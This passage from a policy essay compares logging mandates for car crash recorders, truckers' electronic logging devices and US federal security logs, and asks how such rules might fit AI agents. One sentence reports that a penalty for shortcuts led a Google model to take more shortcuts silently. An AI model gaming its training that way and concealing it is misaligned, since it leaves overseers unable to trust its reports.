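NHTSA couldn't estimate how many lives the longer recordings would save. Earlier recordings had helped the agency investigate sudden acceleration in Toyota cars in 2010, but it is hard to tell how much of any later safety improvement comes from better data.

No carmaker has to meet the 2024 requirements yet. The original deadline was September 2027, but carmakers and an engineering association asked NHTSA to reconsider. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) instead requires a quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles to comply from September 2028, rising to all of them from September 2031, almost 16 years after Congress asked for the rule. NHTSA estimates that the delay will save the industry between $36 million and $90 million, mainly because carmakers can make the change when they next redesign each model.

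Carmakers had warned that they might switch recorders off in models they couldn't redesign in time. In 2024 NHTSA wrote that it did not share this concern, but in 2026 it cited the risk as a reason for the delay. Carmakers could switch recorders off because the standard applies only to cars that have one. A similar rule for AI agents might require any firm that records prompts to keep them for five years, and a firm could respond by not recording prompts. It would probably still record timings and errors, since its engineers need them to fix the agent.

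Almost every new car in the United States has a recorder, but it may save nothing when the only person hurt is someone the car hit. The standard requires the recorder to save its data if the airbags fire or the car's speed changes by about 8 kilometres per hour within 150 milliseconds, and a car that hits a pedestrian may not slow down that sharply. A member of the public and two insurance research groups raised this problem, and NHTSA replied that it was outside the scope of the 2024 rule. The courier is in a similar position to the pedestrian if the shop keeps only the traces that contain errors.

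### Electronic logs in trucks

Federal rules have limited the working hours of interstate truckers since 1937, and drivers and their employers have been evading them for just as long, according to *'Data Driven' Review*, a review of a book about surveillance in trucking. In 2012 Congress required long-distance truckers to record their hours on an electronic logging device connected to the engine. The limits on hours stayed the same, so the change is a useful test of what better records do on their own.

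Many large carriers already used electronic logging devices when the mandate took effect on December 18, 2017. Carriers without them then risked fines (Miller, Bolumole and Schwieterman, 2020, *Electronic Logging Device Compliance of Small and Medium Size Motor Carriers*). Regulators enforced the mandate lightly at first and fully from April 1, 2018. The government had forecast in 2015 that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

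*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) used data from four million roadside inspections to test the effects of federally mandated monitoring devices in trucks. Drivers complied with the limits on their hours much more often, but many also began speeding and driving more aggressively, and the total number of crashes may have gone up. The University of Arkansas summarises the results in *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*.

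Scott and colleagues explain this with offence displacement, a criminological idea that people who can no longer get away with one offence switch to another. Suppose a driver has a 660-mile trip and an 11-hour driving limit. With a paper log, the driver could take 12 hours at an average of 55 miles per hour and write down 11. Once a device records the hours, the driver can finish the trip that day only by averaging 60 miles per hour. The shorter day means less fatigue, but at the higher speed the truck carries 19% more energy into a collision. Whether crashes go up or down depends on which effect is larger.

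The device recorded hours but didn't remove drivers' reason for breaking the rules. They still earned more by driving more miles, and the mandate gave them less time to do it.

The finding on hours is stronger than the finding on crashes, because inspectors check hours directly, while the number of crashes also depends on traffic, weather and freight volume. The large carriers that already had the devices are a natural comparison group, since the mandate changed little for them and they faced the same weather and economy as other carriers. The comparison isn't perfect, because a company with thousands of trucks may train, pay and schedule its drivers differently from someone who owns one.

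Other changes could also have affected the results. Spot Inc's *Effects of the ELD Mandate*, a company's discussion of the study, notes that trucks with engines made before 2000 are exempt, so some carriers may have switched to older trucks. It also raises the possibility that the mandate drove some carriers out of business, which could have changed the industry's average safety record, as with the Texas oil drillers. The government has not been able to confirm that the mandate made roads safer, according to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*.

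LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* describes how the mandate also enabled carriers to monitor their drivers much more widely, because the required device came bundled with other tracking functions. This may have made the mandate more valuable to carriers and worse for drivers. A rule that made firms record every instruction to an AI agent could likewise lead to wider surveillance of the employees who give those instructions.

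Displacement can happen with AI too, as when Google's penalty for shortcuts led a model to take more of them silently. It can also happen when a firm moves money from one safeguard to another. Suppose a regulator requires the refund shop to keep complete logs for a year, and the shop pays for the storage by cancelling its checks on delivery claims. The shop would pass an inspection for complete logs, but its agent would blame the wrong people more often than before. A regulator could detect this by comparing a sample of the entries with the delivery company's records, but that costs more than checking whether a log exists.

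### Security logs in the US government

In 2023 intruders got into US government email accounts that Microsoft hosted. Detailed cloud logs revealed the intrusion, but Microsoft charged extra for them, so a customer on a cheaper plan might never have noticed. After pressure from officials, Microsoft widened free access to the logs. It began with a pilot at a few agencies and then extended access to the rest, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026).

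Microsoft had already built better logs, but only customers who paid for them could use them. A customer deciding whether to pay has little reason to consider the harm to everyone else whose messages an intruder might read, and Microsoft would lose sales by giving the logs away. Official pressure was enough to widen access without a new law, perhaps because the government is such a large customer. Wider access also saved each agency from having to build its own logging system.

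The government had much more trouble improving its own logs. In August 2021, after foreign hackers used software from the company SolarWinds to break into federal networks, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *M-21-31*, a memorandum on security logging. It set rules for what agencies must log, how long they must keep the logs and how they must share them, with four levels of maturity. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 23 agencies two years later and reported the results in *Cybersecurity* (2023).

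| Level | Logs the agency had in place | Deadline | Agencies at this level in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Some of the most critical logs missing | None | 17 |
| 1 | All of the most critical logs | August 2022 | 3 |
| 2 | Those of intermediate importance as well | February 2023 | 0 |
| 3 | All required logs | August 2023 | 3 |

Only three agencies met the final deadline, and two of them credited work they had begun before the memorandum. The third, the National Science Foundation, credited close coordination with its security software provider and a better licence.

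Money was the main obstacle. Officials at 17 agencies cited a lack of funding or other resources, and 17 needed more storage. Twelve had trouble with old or complicated systems, and eight were short of staff. One agency was collecting 7 terabytes of logs a day and would have needed to collect 70. Another expected to take more than nine years to comply unless it received enough money for contractors.

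The memorandum also required agencies to keep logs for 30 months, according to *M-26-14*, a guide by the security vendor Splunk to the rules that replaced the memorandum. The agency that collected 7 terabytes of logs a day kept them for a year, so it held about 2,600 terabytes. Keeping 70 terabytes a day for 30 months would have required storing about 64,000 terabytes, or 25 times as much.

The scoring made the results look worse than they were. An agency stayed at level 0 until all its systems met the requirements for level 1, and one agency was at level 0 despite completing 98% of the work. GAO's figures therefore show how many agencies complied, but they are a poor measure of how much the agencies' logs improved.

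Agencies did better with another requirement from the same period, which was to install software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of attack. OMB set a target of 80% of devices, and by August 2023, 16 of the 23 agencies reported reaching it. Buying this software may be easier than collecting and storing years of logs. But an agency can also plan for an 80% target more easily than for one it can miss because of a single old system.

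OMB withdrew the 2021 memorandum in May 2026. OMB's director wrote in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) that the memorandum had improved agencies' basic capabilities, but that some requirements "proved neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies." At the time, GAO still listed all 19 of its logging recommendations as open.

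The new rules require agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Agencies now report what percentage of their systems have reached each level, so one bad system no longer lowers the whole agency's level. However, each system's level is still that of its weakest element, such as its inventory of equipment or its storage. Every agency must reach the third level, which also requires hashing logs regularly to detect changes. After a suspected intrusion, agencies must give their logs to the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on request. These two requirements make the logs more like an audit record than most firms' debugging logs are.

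It is too early to know whether this version will work better, because agencies have until December 18, 2026 to reach the first level and until July 6, 2027 to reach the third. The deadlines run from August 20, 2026, when CISA published its technical guidance, according to *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026).

### What the mandates changed

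| | Crash recorders | Electronic logs in trucks | Federal security logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to whoever pays | Data for design and for investigating defects | Closer monitoring of drivers | Faster detection of intruders |
| Main cost | $0.87–$5.40 per vehicle for longer recordings, plus development | The device and lost driving time | Storage, staff and replacing old systems |
| Enforcement | Applies only to vehicles with a recorder | Roadside inspections and fines | Deadlines and audits |
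| Effect on records | A common format, with longer recordings still to come | Much better compliance with limits on hours | 3 of 23 agencies met the full standard |
| Effect on harm | Unknown | No confirmed fall in crashes | Unknown |

Truckers complied more than federal agencies did, and inspections probably explain part of the difference. An inspector can check a truck at the roadside and the carrier can be fined the same day, while an agency that misses a deadline mostly gets another recommendation from GAO. But truckers also had an easier task, because a carrier could buy a finished device, while an agency had to connect hundreds of systems, some of them very old. Strict penalties would not have given the agencies more money or staff.

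The weak evidence that these mandates reduced harm gives little reason to expect that a logging mandate alone will make agents safer. Better records could still be useful. Investigators use crash data to find defects, and fixing those defects may prevent crashes years later. Logs also do little until someone with the power to act reads them. The truckers' logs changed behaviour quickly because inspectors were already reading them.

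### How well do these cases fit AI agents?

The crash recorder is the closest match for agent tracing. Both are cheap to add to a system the firm is already building, both spread without a mandate, and both can fall short of what an investigator needs. Regulators should therefore focus less on requiring a log and more on its content, its format and how an outsider can get it. The federal memorandum shows the risk of requiring too much. A rule that firms keep everything for years could cost so much that they fail to comply, while one limited to actions that move money or affect someone's pay would need far less storage.

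But agents change much faster than cars. Claude Code's default approval settings, for example, changed in August 2026. If a standard for agents took 16 years to update, the version being replaced today would have been written long before agents built on language models existed. A rule that listed exact data fields could soon describe products that are no longer sold.

The new federal logging rules suggest a way around this. The memorandum sets lasting goals, such as identifying whose account performed an action and what data it changed, and leaves the technical details to guidance that CISA must review at least once a year. After an update, agencies have 30 days to revise their plans and 120 days to reach the third level again. That pace would suit AI agents better, though small firms might struggle to keep up. CISA also encourages operators of critical infrastructure to measure their logging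 against the guidance, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, so private firms may start to use it before the law requires it.

Frequent updates still leave the problem of deciding what counts as harm. Sensors can detect a crash, although the trigger can miss collisions with pedestrians, but no sensor can detect a false sentence in an order record. A regulator could instead require a full record whenever an agent takes certain actions, such as paying someone, deleting data or blaming an identifiable person for a loss. Software can easily recognise the first two, but recognising blame requires a model to judge what the agent wrote, and the model will sometimes be wrong.

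Agent logs are also far more sensitive than the data in crash recorders, which don't store names, locations or conversations and constantly overwrite their data unless there is a crash. Even so, more than 950 individuals commented on the 2012 proposal, and most of the comments NHTSA received raised privacy concerns. Many people wrongly believed that the recorders would track them all the time. A full record of an agent's work can contain private conversations, so the privacy objection would be much stronger.

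Congress addressed many of the concerns about cars in 2015 by making the data the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee. Anyone else generally needs that person's consent or a court order to get it, with some exceptions, such as safety research that doesn't identify anyone. This rule is harder to apply to agents, because one refund trace can contain the customer's messages, the shop's business rules and a claim about the courier. If the law gave the whole trace to the shop, the courier would need the shop's consent or a court order to see even the claim about itself. If the customer owned the trace, the courier would have to ask someone who has already received a refund and has little reason to reply.
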